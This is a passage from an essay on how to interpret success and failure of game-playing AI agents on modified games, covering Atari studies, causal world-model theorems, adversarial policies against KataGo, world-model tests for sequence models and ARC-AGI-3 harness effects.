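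The 2018 competition for learning agents included a planning agent, OLETS, for comparison. Developers could train their agents on two levels of each game, and the organisers tested them on three others. In one game, DQN scored 61.5 on the third level, which was very similar to one of the training levels, and OLETS scored 41.7. On the fourth level, DQN scored −1 and OLETS 48.6. Random play scored 0.2 there, so DQN showed none of the skill it had shown on the third level. OLETS did much worse on the fifth level than on the others, but its score of 3.1 was still higher than DQN's 0.3.

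More varied training can reduce this weakness in learning agents. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe an agent that trained on newly generated levels, which gradually got harder as it improved. What it learned was less specific to particular levels, much as random openings had helped in Amidar.

Planning agents are also sensitive to test conditions. *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents* (Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2016) studied winners of the 2014 and 2015 competitions and two sample agents, and found that changing the conditions changed the agents' ranking. These agents do most of their computation during play, so a shortcut learned in training is a less likely explanation than it is for DQN. A ranking of planning methods may hold under one set of conditions and not another.

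### Large pretrained models

A large language model may have learned a lot about Pong before it first plays the game. In *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast specialist agents, which learn one game thoroughly, with pretrained models, which are meant to reuse their abilities across many games. They treat playing one game well and transferring to another as separate achievements. They judge that broad pretraining lets a model work with more kinds of game interface, but that the model still depends on structure specific to each game.

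Luo and colleagues cite tests of two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which a model has to discover the rules and the goal without written instructions. These scores do not show whether a model would keep playing well if a familiar game changed, because there are no earlier scores to compare them with.

An experiment like the Atari ones would have one pretrained model play ordinary Pong and then Pong with an opponent that freezes. The model might do better than DQN because it learned in pretraining that the aim is to hit the ball. It might do worse in some versions if it followed the rules it had learned instead of responding to what was happening on the screen. The poor results of small networks trained on one game are weak evidence for either prediction.

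## What does failure on a changed game show?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents can't keep up their performance on most simplified games, "demonstrating their inability to learn meaningful, correctly aligned policies". They measured only a fall in scores, and to draw this conclusion they have to assume that an agent that had learned how the game works would also play the changed version well.

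That holds only under further assumptions. The changed game must be no harder than the original. The goal and the best way to play must be the same, or the agent must be able to see how they have changed. The researcher must have changed only what they meant to change. The agent must still recognise the objects on the screen, and it must be able to turn what it knows into the right moves. If S stands for "the agent has learned the structure of the game" and A₁ to A₅ for these assumptions, then

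S and A₁ and A₂ and A₃ and A₄ and A₅ ⇒ good play.

Bad play shows that at least one of the six is false, but not which one. A researcher who wants to attribute the failure to S has to show that the other explanations are unlikely.

### Changes to the goal or the best policy

One of the River Raid versions in the 2025 tests changes the goal. The player flies a jet along a river and earns points by shooting things. Shooting a fuel depot normally earns 20 points, but in the version called "exploding fuels" it loses the player 80. PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 7,972. The other pixel-based agents' scores fell by about 60%, and even random play scored 44% less.

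Shooting a depot now leaves the score 100 points lower than it would in the original game, so an agent that shot 82 depots per episode and played exactly as before would lose about as much as PPO did. The agents' weights were fixed during the test, so the agents couldn't learn from the penalties. If the depots look the same, a person who understood ordinary River Raid perfectly would also shoot them until they noticed the score. This version still counts towards the average drop that Blüml and colleagues report for each agent.

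Other modifications leave the scoring alone but remove a source of points. In Seaquest, the player's submarine shoots sharks and enemy submarines and rescues divers. With the sharks and enemy submarines removed, an agent that relied on shooting will score nothing unless it has also learned to rescue divers. A score of zero is good evidence that it hasn't. But the agent may have learned only to shoot because that was an easier way to earn reward in training.

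In Freeway, stopping the cars leaves the goal unchanged but may alter the best policy. In the ordinary game, it is sensible to wait when a car blocks the way, because the car will soon move on. If the car never moves, an agent that waits for it will wait until the game ends. This might be why some agents never got across, though only a record of their moves could confirm it. Such an agent would have learned that blocking cars soon move on, which was true in every game it had played. The modification also moves some of the cars to preset positions, which its name does not indicate.

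Because modifications like these make comparisons ambiguous, Delfosse and colleagues want researchers who use JAXtari to report results separately for visual changes, changes in game behaviour, changes in reward, simplifications and harder variants. They have labelled each existing modification with its intended category and expected effect. JAXtari can also turn bonuses into penalties or penalise an agent for punching. A drop in performance after such a change is weak evidence of what the agent learned from the original rewards. A drop after a recolouring can't be due to a new goal, so an average of the two is hard to interpret.

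### Failures of recognition

An agent that works from pixels has to recognise the objects before it can respond to them. If a change of colour disrupts recognition, the agent may play badly even though its strategy would still work.

When Blüml and colleagues turned the player red in Boxing, the pixel-based PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1. An agent that received the objects as plain shapes scored 96 before and after the change, and one that received a list of objects scored 87 both times. So agents can learn to box well without using colour, and the pixel-based agent probably failed because it lost track of the player. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the three agents are separate networks and may have learned different strategies.

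The PPO agents received greyscale images, so a recoloured object that is as bright as the background can be obvious to a person but invisible to the agent. Researchers can check for this by looking at the images the agent receives. If the object has vanished from them, the agent's failure is not evidence about what it learned.

Witty and colleagues looked for failures of recognition in Amidar. They recorded the activity of the last layer of the agent's network in each test state and measured how far it was from the activity in training states. The distances were large for boards with filled segments and for new starting positions, where the agent did worst. They concluded that the network did not "recognize" these states. They also noted that a network could fail in the opposite way, by treating two states as alike when their difference matters.

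Unfamiliarity explains the agent's failure less well in Amidar than in Boxing. The agent fills in segments in every game, so it had seen filled segments many times. Only their presence at the start was new. If it couldn't cope with familiar objects in a new combination, it hadn't learned to treat the segments as separate things, each either filled or not.

Whether a failure of recognition counts against the agent depends on the claim being tested. If the agent fails because it doesn't recognise a recoloured boxer, that refutes the claim that it can play whatever colour the boxer is, but it may still have learned when to step forward and punch.

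### Performance and competence

An agent might also know what to do and be unable to show it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics and developmental psychology the distinction between what a system knows (competence) and what it does when tested (performance). Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. In experiments, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

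Removing an obstacle can also confirm that the competence is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so the researchers who raised the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky among people taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each. For example, some image-recognition networks confidently label some noise patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so their answers can look absurd. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the networks more often than they would by chance.

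A Pong agent may track the ball correctly and still miss a faster one, because its paddle can't get there in time. Some agents have a second output that, like a baby's stare, could reveal information their actions don't. PPO agents, such as the CoinRun agents, have a critic that estimates future reward. Suppose a PPO agent plays Pong against a frozen paddle. If the critic's estimate falls sharply just before the ball passes the agent's paddle, the network has information about the ball that its moves don't reveal. This check wouldn't work for DQN, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, so if it moves the wrong way, its estimates have ranked the actions wrongly too.

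Firestone also describes networks that call a cat-shaped object with elephant skin an elephant. When other researchers trained networks on images in which texture didn't indicate what the object was, the networks learned to identify objects by shape. They had been able to use shape all along, but their earlier training hadn't required it. Similarly, Pong agents play well when they are trained from the start against an opponent that freezes.

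But this defends the training method, not the agent that failed. Retraining changes the network's weights, so the new network's success doesn't show that the old one could predict where the ball was going. The old network has a hidden competence only if something it does now reveals it, such as a falling estimate of reward.

Some failures remain even after every such allowance. Nine image-recognition networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but remained at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone considered limits on eyesight, limits on the available answers and a mismatch between the tasks, and found that none explained the result.

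### The defence by simplification

Blüml and colleagues designed their study to address the objection that the changed games were harder. They define a simplification as a change that doesn't lower people's scores. They argue that difficulty can't explain why agents do worse after such a change.

The argument is most convincing for Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest, where people scored about five times as much after the change. It hardly works for Boxing, where people lost by an average of 2.8 points in the original game and 0.9 in the changed one, while random play won by 1.5 and 1.1 points. People had no measurable skill in the original game, so their scores can't show whether the red player made the game harder. The formula for performance change still gives them a 53% improvement.

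"Failure" in these comparisons also means that the agent played worse than it had before, though it may still play as well as the people. For example, against the opponent that freezes, PPO averaged −15 and people averaged −12, with overlapping 95% intervals.

People also had the advantage that they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the changed version, while the agents could not. They were beginners and always played that version last, so they might have improved even if the game had stayed the same. Practice is unlikely to explain a fivefold increase, but it could explain the rise from 238 to 287 in Space Invaders. A control group that played the original game twice would show how much scores rise with practice alone. The study's website logged every action and reward, so the researchers could also examine each person's first episode after the change, before they had much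 time to learn.

People also brought knowledge that they hadn't learned from the game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this helps. They built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They made several versions with the same rules and shortest route but different graphics, and had 120 people play each one without being told the goal.

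| Graphics | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| The same, with many dummy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All visual clues about objects hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

So many people gave up on the last version that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

The new graphics might have been harder to make out. To test this, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes. Disguising the objects, adding dummy blocks or hiding where it was possible to walk made no significant difference to how long the agent took to learn. Only giving every platform and ladder a different look slowed learning, to about half the usual speed. The experiment shows that a change that severely hinders people can have a mild effect on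 a learner that lacks their prior knowledge. It doesn't show that a trained agent would cope with new graphics, because the agent learned each version from scratch.

People may equally do well in a changed game for reasons other than what they learned in the original. They know from life that a parked car is safe to walk past, whereas a Freeway agent has met only moving ones. In the study by Blüml and colleagues, people also read a description of the game's objective, scoring and controls before they played. A Kangaroo player therefore knew that the aim was to reach the joey, even if they had never managed it in the ordinary game. The researchers could test how much people had learned from the original by having a separate group play only the changed version. If that group scored just as well, the success of the others would be little evidence of how well people transfer what they learn from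 one game to another.

Prior knowledge can also lower people's scores. Dubey and colleagues had 30 people play a simple game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. The players went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and random play collected almost four times as much reward as they did. So a fall in human scores doesn't prove that a change made the game harder for everyone.

Blüml and colleagues say that their descriptions of the changes and their user study support treating all 15 changes as simplifications. However, human scores fell slightly on Bank Heist and by more on Ms. Pac-Man, and the new Ms. Pac-Man maze is not a simplification by their definition. For that game, the comparison shows only that agents' scores fell more than people's.

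These 15 modifications were chosen partly because most agents were already known to do worse on them. They therefore can't show how often agents fail on simplifications in general, though each individual drop is still real. In StarGunner, a shooting game, stopping the flying enemies from moving raised DQN's score from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106, but lowered PPO's from 29,288 to 4,244. People played a different StarGunner modification, which removed the mountains.

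The human scores therefore make greater difficulty an unlikely explanation in some games, at least for players with human knowledge. They are much weaker evidence against a changed goal or an unfamiliar picture, because people can use what they already know to deal with both. Blüml and colleagues also concede that it can be hard to say how much a given drop means without a common scale of difficulty.

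### Controls that use other agents

The benchmark agents that Witty and colleagues trained on their changed versions of Amidar also serve as a control for difficulty. The table gives all five agents' rewards as a percentage of the ordinary agent's reward in the ordinary game.

| Change to Amidar | Reward of an agent trained on it |
|---|---|
| One line segment added | 94% |
| New starting position | 90% |
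| One to four segments filled in | 77% |
| One enemy moved along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

The ordinary agent often failed to cross a single segment from new starting positions. Difficulty can explain only a small part of that failure, because an agent trained with such positions earned 90% of the usual reward. When enemies were removed, the control failed, so if the ordinary agent also does badly there, we can't tell why.

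A successful control still doesn't show that an agent could have learned the right behaviour from the original game. An agent trained on River Raid with exploding fuel would presumably learn to leave the depots alone, but it couldn't learn that from the ordinary game.

Another control is to vary the size of the change. Blüml and colleagues moved the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel and by three. i-DQN scored 3,225 in the original game, 3,853 after the one-pixel shift and 1,037 after the three-pixel shift, while DQN's score fell at both steps. A one-pixel shift can hardly make the game harder or change its goal, so the drop in DQN's score after that shift must have another cause.

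Varying the size of a change is most useful when the suspected shortcut predicts how large the effect should be. Suppose a researcher draws the opponent's paddle in Pong a few pixels too high in the image that the agent receives, without changing the game itself. An agent that relies entirely on this paddle should place its own too high by about the same distance, and doubling the shift should double the error. If the altered image merely confuses the agent, its error need not be proportional to the shift.

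A sham change, like a sham operation in medicine, copies the procedure without the part that is supposed to matter. For the Pong test, HackAtari could write the opponent's current position back into memory at every step, which should have no effect. If the agent's score falls, the software caused the drop. A sham can also be a visible change that leaves the suspected cue intact, such as a new colour for the opponent's paddle. The red bricks in Breakout, which did not lower PPO's score, served as this kind of sham, though unintentionally.

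Brief retraining can show how much of an agent's skill is still usable. After recolouring a game, a researcher could freeze the later layers of the network and retrain only the early ones, which process the image. If the agent soon plays well again, its strategy was probably intact. A new agent should get the same amount of training for comparison, in case the changed game is just quick to learn. The retraining must also be short, so that the agent doesn't have time to relearn the game. Witty and colleagues retrained their agents for 25 million steps, half as long as the original training, which is enough to learn a good deal from scratch.

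### From failure to a specific shortcut

A failure supports the claim that an agent learned a shortcut if the change breaks the link between the cue and the right action but leaves the agent everything it needs to play well. Similar agents should be able to learn the changed game, and an equally noticeable change that leaves the cue alone should do little harm to the agent's play. Above all, the agent should make the mistakes that relying on the shortcut would produce.

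Pong with a frozen opponent meets most of these conditions. The ball is still visible and moves as before, agents trained on the changed version play well, and a readable agent's decision tree had already suggested reliance on the opponent's paddle. The claim that agents rely on that paddle doesn't extend to all of them, since IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6. The scores also don't show where the agents put their own paddles, which would be the most direct evidence.

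We can illustrate the strength of that evidence with invented numbers. Suppose an agent either uses the shortcut of relying on the opponent's paddle or is disrupted by the unusual situation. If a low score has a probability of 0.95 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, observing one multiplies the odds in favour of the shortcut by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. Now suppose the agent keeps moving to the height at which the opponent froze. If this behaviour has a probability of 0.9 with the shortcut and 0.1 without it, observing it multiplies the odds by 9.

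The claim that an agent doesn't understand the game can't be tested this way. It doesn't predict where the paddle will go, and any of the other explanations could account for a low score. It also covers everything there is to learn in a game, and agents that rely on a shortcut have usually learned part of it. A Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle can still bring its own paddle to a chosen height in time to meet the ball. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin could still get over obstacles in new levels.

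## What does success on changed games show?

A Pong agent that still returns the ball after the opponent freezes can't be relying on the opponent's paddle alone. Researchers usually want to conclude more broadly that the agent has learned how the game works. The best support for this comes from two theorems. One shows that an agent that copes with changes to its environment must have learned a model of that environment, and the other shows the same for an agent that can reach many goals. But both theorems assume far more than a handful of modified games can test.

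### Coping with every change

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved the theorem about changes. They describe an environment as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some variables and makes one decision, and a known utility function scores the result.

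The changes are local interventions, each of which alters a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable, such as fixing its value or moving an object five pixels to the right. A mixture of interventions applies one of several at random, with stated probabilities.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

1. The agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine its score.
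2. No single policy is best however the environment behaves.
3. The agent makes the best decision under every mixture of local interventions, including those that hide some of what it normally observes.

Under these assumptions, the agent's decisions determine the arrows and probabilities for everything that influences the utility, except in finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes the payoff's spread but never its average. If the agent falls short of the best expected utility by at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate model. For small δ, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and the model may lack weak causal links.

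The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches its choice. For example, in a game where a ball lands on the left or the right, the agent scores a point by choosing the same side without seeing the ball. We want to find p, the probability that the ball lands on the left when the opponent's paddle is fixed on the left, but we can observe only the agent's choices.

1. We tell the agent that the opponent's paddle will be fixed on the left. It chooses left, so p is at least one half.
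2. We tell it instead that the ball will be placed on the right. It chooses right.
3. We mix the two changes, applying the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. Choosing left now earns qp points on average, and choosing right earns 1 − qp.
4. We raise q from 0 until the agent switches from right to left. At that point the two choices are equally good, so qp = 1 − qp and p = 1/(2q).

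If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8. We then repeat the procedure with the opponent's paddle fixed on the right. If the ball still lands on the left with probability 0.8, the paddle has no influence on the ball, however closely the two matched in training. We could detect an agent that treated the paddle as the cause of the ball's position, because it would switch at q = 0.5 in the first case. The full proof applies this method first to the direct causes of the utility, then to more remote ones.

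In this example the agent knows which change we made. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so an agent that copes with unknown changes needs at least as much knowledge as one that copes with known changes.

The first assumption excludes most games, including Pong, where moving the paddle affects where the ball goes next. Richens and Everitt expected the result to hold without that assumption. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version for agents whose actions change the environment, and they show how to apply it to sequences of decisions in partially observed environments.

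### Reaching many goals

The second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), is about an agent that receives a goal along with its observations. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the key, then the door", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy could achieve.

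The environment must have finitely many states, rules that don't change over time, at least two actions, and some route from every state to every other. The agent must also see the full state and choose its actions without randomness. Its policy then determines an estimate T̂ of the transition probabilities T(s′|s, a), with an error of at most

√( 2T(1 − T) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where T is short for T(s′|s, a).

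The proof again uses the point where the agent switches its choice. Suppose a jump in a platform game succeeds 70% of the time, and we want to recover that number from the agent's choices. The agent must attempt the jump 100 times from the same spot, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, landing at most r jumps or landing more than r. When r is 40, a good agent chooses the goal of landing more than 40. As we raise r, it switches to the other goal at the median number of successful jumps, which is 70, so we estimate the probability as 0.7.

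This works even if the agent isn't very good. Suppose δ is 0.5, so the agent only has to succeed half as often as the best policy. It may then pick the worse bet when r is between 68 and 71, where the two bets are nearly equal, but at any other r the worse bet would fail that requirement. We can therefore still tell that the probability of landing the jump is close to 0.7. The general formula gives a looser bound. This goal has a depth of 201, because the initial bet takes one step and each attempt takes two, and at that depth the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.065.

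The guarantee does not hold for agents that are optimal only for immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work immediately, but not how likely it is to work.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth, their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to pursue deeper goals. So good average performance may sometimes be enough for the method to work, at least in an environment this small.

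*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose actions at random and to environments they can't fully observe. For random agents, δ has to be below one half and the estimate is less accurate. The new proof also requires a narrower range of goals. In the original proof, a goal like "land more than 60 of 100 jumps" combines every order in which successes and failures could occur. The new proof needs only goals that combine two sequences, although the number of such goals still grows exponentially with depth.

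These results are much stronger than the "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often summarise as the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in that theorem could be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

### How far a few modified games fall short

The second theorem requires giving the agent different goals, but an ordinary Atari agent has no input for a goal. The theorem also assumes a fixed environment, whereas most modifications in HackAtari and JAXtari change the environment and keep the goal. Richens and colleagues show that coping with changed environments takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent can plan for new goals if it knows how often two things happen together, but if a change breaks the link between them, it also needs to know which one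 causes the other.

The first theorem is closer to what researchers do with modified games, but it requires success under every mixture of changes. In the five-column game, a local intervention on the ball can map each column to any of the five, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible rules. The opponent's paddle has just as many, so even this small game has about 9.8 million combinations before any mixing. Blüml and colleagues tested one to four modified versions of each Atari game.

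Suppose a researcher fixes the opponent's paddle in the middle column and the agent still catches every ball. This test covers four of the 20 combinations that never occurred in training. In the other 16, the agent could still go to any of the five columns, so 5¹⁶, or about 153 billion, policies would have passed. The test does rule out the policy of following the opponent's paddle. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with a smaller set of changes has learned some, but not all, of the causal structure. A passed test supports a claim about the particular link that the modification broke.

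The theorems also compare the agent with the best possible play in the changed game. An unchanged score is a weaker result, since an agent can keep its score with a bad strategy, such as the Kangaroo agent's strategy of punching monkeys instead of climbing.

In both theorems, saying that an agent "contains" a model means that someone who knew all the agent's choices could calculate the model from them. Richens and colleagues say this doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorems would also apply to a giant table that listed the right action for every goal and every history, because someone could calculate the transition probabilities from the table too.

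### Lookup tables

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used such a table to argue that behaviour can't establish intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could hold an intelligent conversation, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking in advance. On his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

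The same argument applies to any finite test of a game-playing agent. If the test consists of 30 modified games with fixed random seeds, a long enough list of button presses will pass all of them. Witty and colleagues describe a small example, a grid-crossing agent with a table that stores a value for every reachable cell. A tester without the training record can't know what such a table covers.

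One reply to Block is that his machine couldn't exist, since there are far too many possible conversations to store. He accepted this and said that the machine only had to be possible in principle. But storage matters for a claim about a real agent. The networks in the JAXtari experiments have about 1.7 million weights, which at 32 bits each hold about 54 million bits. If we divide the Pong screen into 100 steps in each direction, the ball's two coordinates and the heights of the two paddles give 100 million situations, even ignoring the ball's speed. Storing one of three actions for each situation would take about 160 million bits, which is more than the network can hold.

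If such an agent plays well from starting positions chosen at random from the whole range, it can't be using a table of this kind and must have some shorter rule. That rule may still be a shortcut, since "go where the opponent's paddle is" takes hardly any storage. The storage argument therefore rules out memorisation, but researchers still need modified games to tell one rule from another.

### Training that covers the test

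An agent may also pass because its training included the changes in the test. In domain randomisation, the designer randomly varies properties such as colours, sizes, speeds and friction during training, so that the agent has to cope with the whole range. Engineers often use it for robots that learn in simulation, because the real world will differ from the simulator in ways they can't predict exactly.

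Success within that range shows that the training worked, but it isn't evidence of generalisation. The same was true of the Breakout agent that had already played with every paddle width.

Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests that an agent trained like this has learned more, since a policy that does well under a wide enough set of changes has to reflect the causal structure. They argue that training for reward across many environments gives agents an incentive to learn a causal model, although agents can only do so if the training data contain enough information to identify one.

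Researchers can still test such an agent by keeping some of the variation out of its training. If a game has ten properties with ten settings each, there are ten billion versions. An agent that trains for 50,000 episodes, each in a different version, sees one in 200,000 of them. Nearly every test version will therefore be a new combination of familiar settings, and success shows that the agent can handle such combinations. To find out whether it can also handle unfamiliar settings, researchers can leave out a range of values, such as the three highest ball speeds, or a whole property, such as gravity. They should report which of these they left out.

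### Tuning to a published set of changes

The lists of modifications in HackAtari and JAXtari are public, so developers can use them to improve their agents before reporting a score. This can distort the results even if no agent trains on the modified games. For example, a developer might train agents with different network designs and settings on the original game only, then publish the one that does best on the modified versions.

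A developer might train 20 equally robust agents whose measured performance changes vary by chance around −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of the 20 would score about −0.31 on average. Most of this apparent improvement would disappear on a new set of modifications, because the developer selected the agent partly for luck.

Repeated tuning can also produce real but narrow improvements. Giving an agent object masks instead of pixels protects it from every colour change on the list of modifications, but doesn't help it with a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man. If half the modifications are colour changes, the average score will overstate what the agent gained.

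A held-out set of modifications solves much of this problem if developers rarely see their results on it. JAXtari makes new modifications fairly easy to write, so a tester could also create some after the developer submits the agent. Luo and colleagues add that success on held-out levels doesn't by itself show that an agent can transfer to another game, where the actions may have different meanings and the goal may differ. So the held-out tests should vary whatever the developer claims the agent can handle.

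### High win rates and KataGo

Even very many successes can hide a systematic failure. The clearest example is KataGo, a Go program that normally plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and learned by playing against itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it doesn't play Go well in general. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo fails to detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. People can learn the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training.

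Self-play had almost never led to such positions, so they had almost no effect on KataGo's win rate. If a program passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 0.3% of tests drawn in the same way. But an opponent doesn't choose positions at random, and once it has found the ones where the program fails, it can steer every game towards them.

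Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In each case they trained a new attacker against the defended program:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding positions from earlier attacks to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training KataGo against new attackers | 81% |
| A new program with a different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

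The defences protected against some known attacks, but most of the effective new attacks were further versions of the ring attack. The programs had therefore probably learned to recognise particular examples of it. A researcher who tested them only against the original attacker might have concluded that they now judged rings of stones correctly. The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that KataGo's type of network was the only cause of the weakness.

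KataGo must have learned a great deal about capturing stones to beat professionals, but its record didn't establish that it applies the capture rule to groups of every shape. Under Richens and Everitt's theorem, a new opponent is a change to the environment. KataGo's regret is large against some opponents, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition despite its high average against ordinary ones.

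Search can also hide faults in a network. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, studied AlphaZero, a program of the same general type as KataGo. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead to choose a move. Grupen found specific failures in both of the network's outputs that the search disguised. Because the network and search together can produce a good move even when the network has misjudged the position, a researcher who wants to know what the network has learned should also test it with the search turned off.

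### Different moves, same position

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test for models that predict sequences, using the structure of the game directly. It considers models that learn from lists of moves and are never shown the board. These models are usually tested on whether the next move they suggest is legal, but a model can pass that test having learned very little about the game. In Connect Four on a very tall board, for example, columns rarely fill up, so a model that treats every column as always open will nearly always suggest a legal move.

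Vafa and colleagues proposed two tests that go beyond the next move. In the compression test, two different sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, two sequences lead to different positions, and the model should identify continuations that are legal after only one of them. These continuations may have to be several moves long, since two positions can allow the same next moves and differ only later. The tests correspond roughly to invariance and sensitivity. A model that allows every continuation would pass the compression test but fail the distinction test.

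They applied the tests to models trained on taxi routes through New York, among other examples. The models almost always suggested valid turns but did poorly on the tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a model's routes, it contained streets that don't exist. For one model, forcing a detour at 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from nearly all to about two thirds. Like freezing a paddle in Pong, forcing detours modifies the task, and it revealed a weakness that ordinary routes had not.

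In Othello, a model trained on randomly generated games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games leave out many positions that random play reaches. Amidar agents likewise became more robust after random openings. Richens and Everitt cite earlier work that found a representation of the board inside an Othello model. The later tests suggest that whether a model's behaviour fits the rules depends heavily on its training data.

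In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues use an "inductive bias probe" to test how a model generalises from little data. They train it briefly on small, newly invented tasks in which the answer depends only on the true state, then examine its answers to new cases. If the model generalises by state, it should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same state. One model predicted the orbits of planets accurately but didn't apply Newton's laws when they adapted it to related tasks. Their Othello models tended to group together different boards that had the same legal next moves. The legal moves were enough for the task these models were originally trained on.

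The probe needs further training, so it doesn't measure zero-shot behaviour. A similar test for a game-playing agent with internal memory would be simpler. The researcher would bring the game to the same state by two routes and check whether the agent then plays the same way. If the future of the game depends only on the current state, a difference in play that affects the return would show that the agent has kept track of the route when it only needed the state.

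### Unfamiliar games and the harness

The most direct way to avoid memorised games is to use games the system has never seen, as ARC-AGI-3 does. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports official scores on games it has not made public. People can solve all of the games, but the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

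Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day. The foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) explains that the two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. It sends the game's state to the model, sends the model's actions back, and controls what the model can still see of earlier moves. The foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, produced the lower score. Its Provider Adapter harness produced the higher score, using features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text available to it while it works.

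The model was the same in both cases, so the difference of 37 percentage points can't reflect a difference in what it had learned in training. A game that takes hundreds of moves produces a long record, and a model that loses the early part may have to rediscover rules it had already worked out. The better harness may have let the model use an ability that the standard one obstructed, which would fit Firestone's distinction between competence and performance. It may also have done part of the task itself, by keeping the record in a form that suits these games. We can't tell from the two scores alone how much each effect contributed.

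The relevant score depends on the claim. The foundation uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies. Someone who wants to know what a complete product can do in an unfamiliar game should test it with the harness it comes with. In either case, the score measures how well the model and harness generalise together, so a claim that a model "generalises" should name both.

It is also harder to establish that a game is new to these models than to an Atari agent that has played only one game. Developers can practise on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and build others like them, so the official games may be of a familiar type even if their details are new. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% could reflect better general reasoning, more practice with games of this type, or both. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to run the same model, with the same harness, on the public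 games and on new games that differ from them in a known way.

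## Can behavioural tests replace looking inside the agent?

Testing an agent in a modified game shows what it does, but not how its network produces that behaviour. To find that out, researchers have often examined the network itself, usually with saliency maps. Behavioural tests have cast doubt on many conclusions drawn from those maps, but other methods of examining networks have answered questions that records of play had left open.

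### Testing what saliency maps suggest

Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers that cited methods of making saliency maps. In 11 of these, researchers used the maps to support a total of 46 claims about how an agent behaves. In all 46, they took a highlighted area to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental support. For one of these, the extra evidence was more saliency maps from more games, so researchers had tested only two of the 46 claims by changing what the agent saw.

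Atrey and colleagues then stated three of their own claims in testable form, edited the game state, and checked whether the saliency changed as each claim implied.

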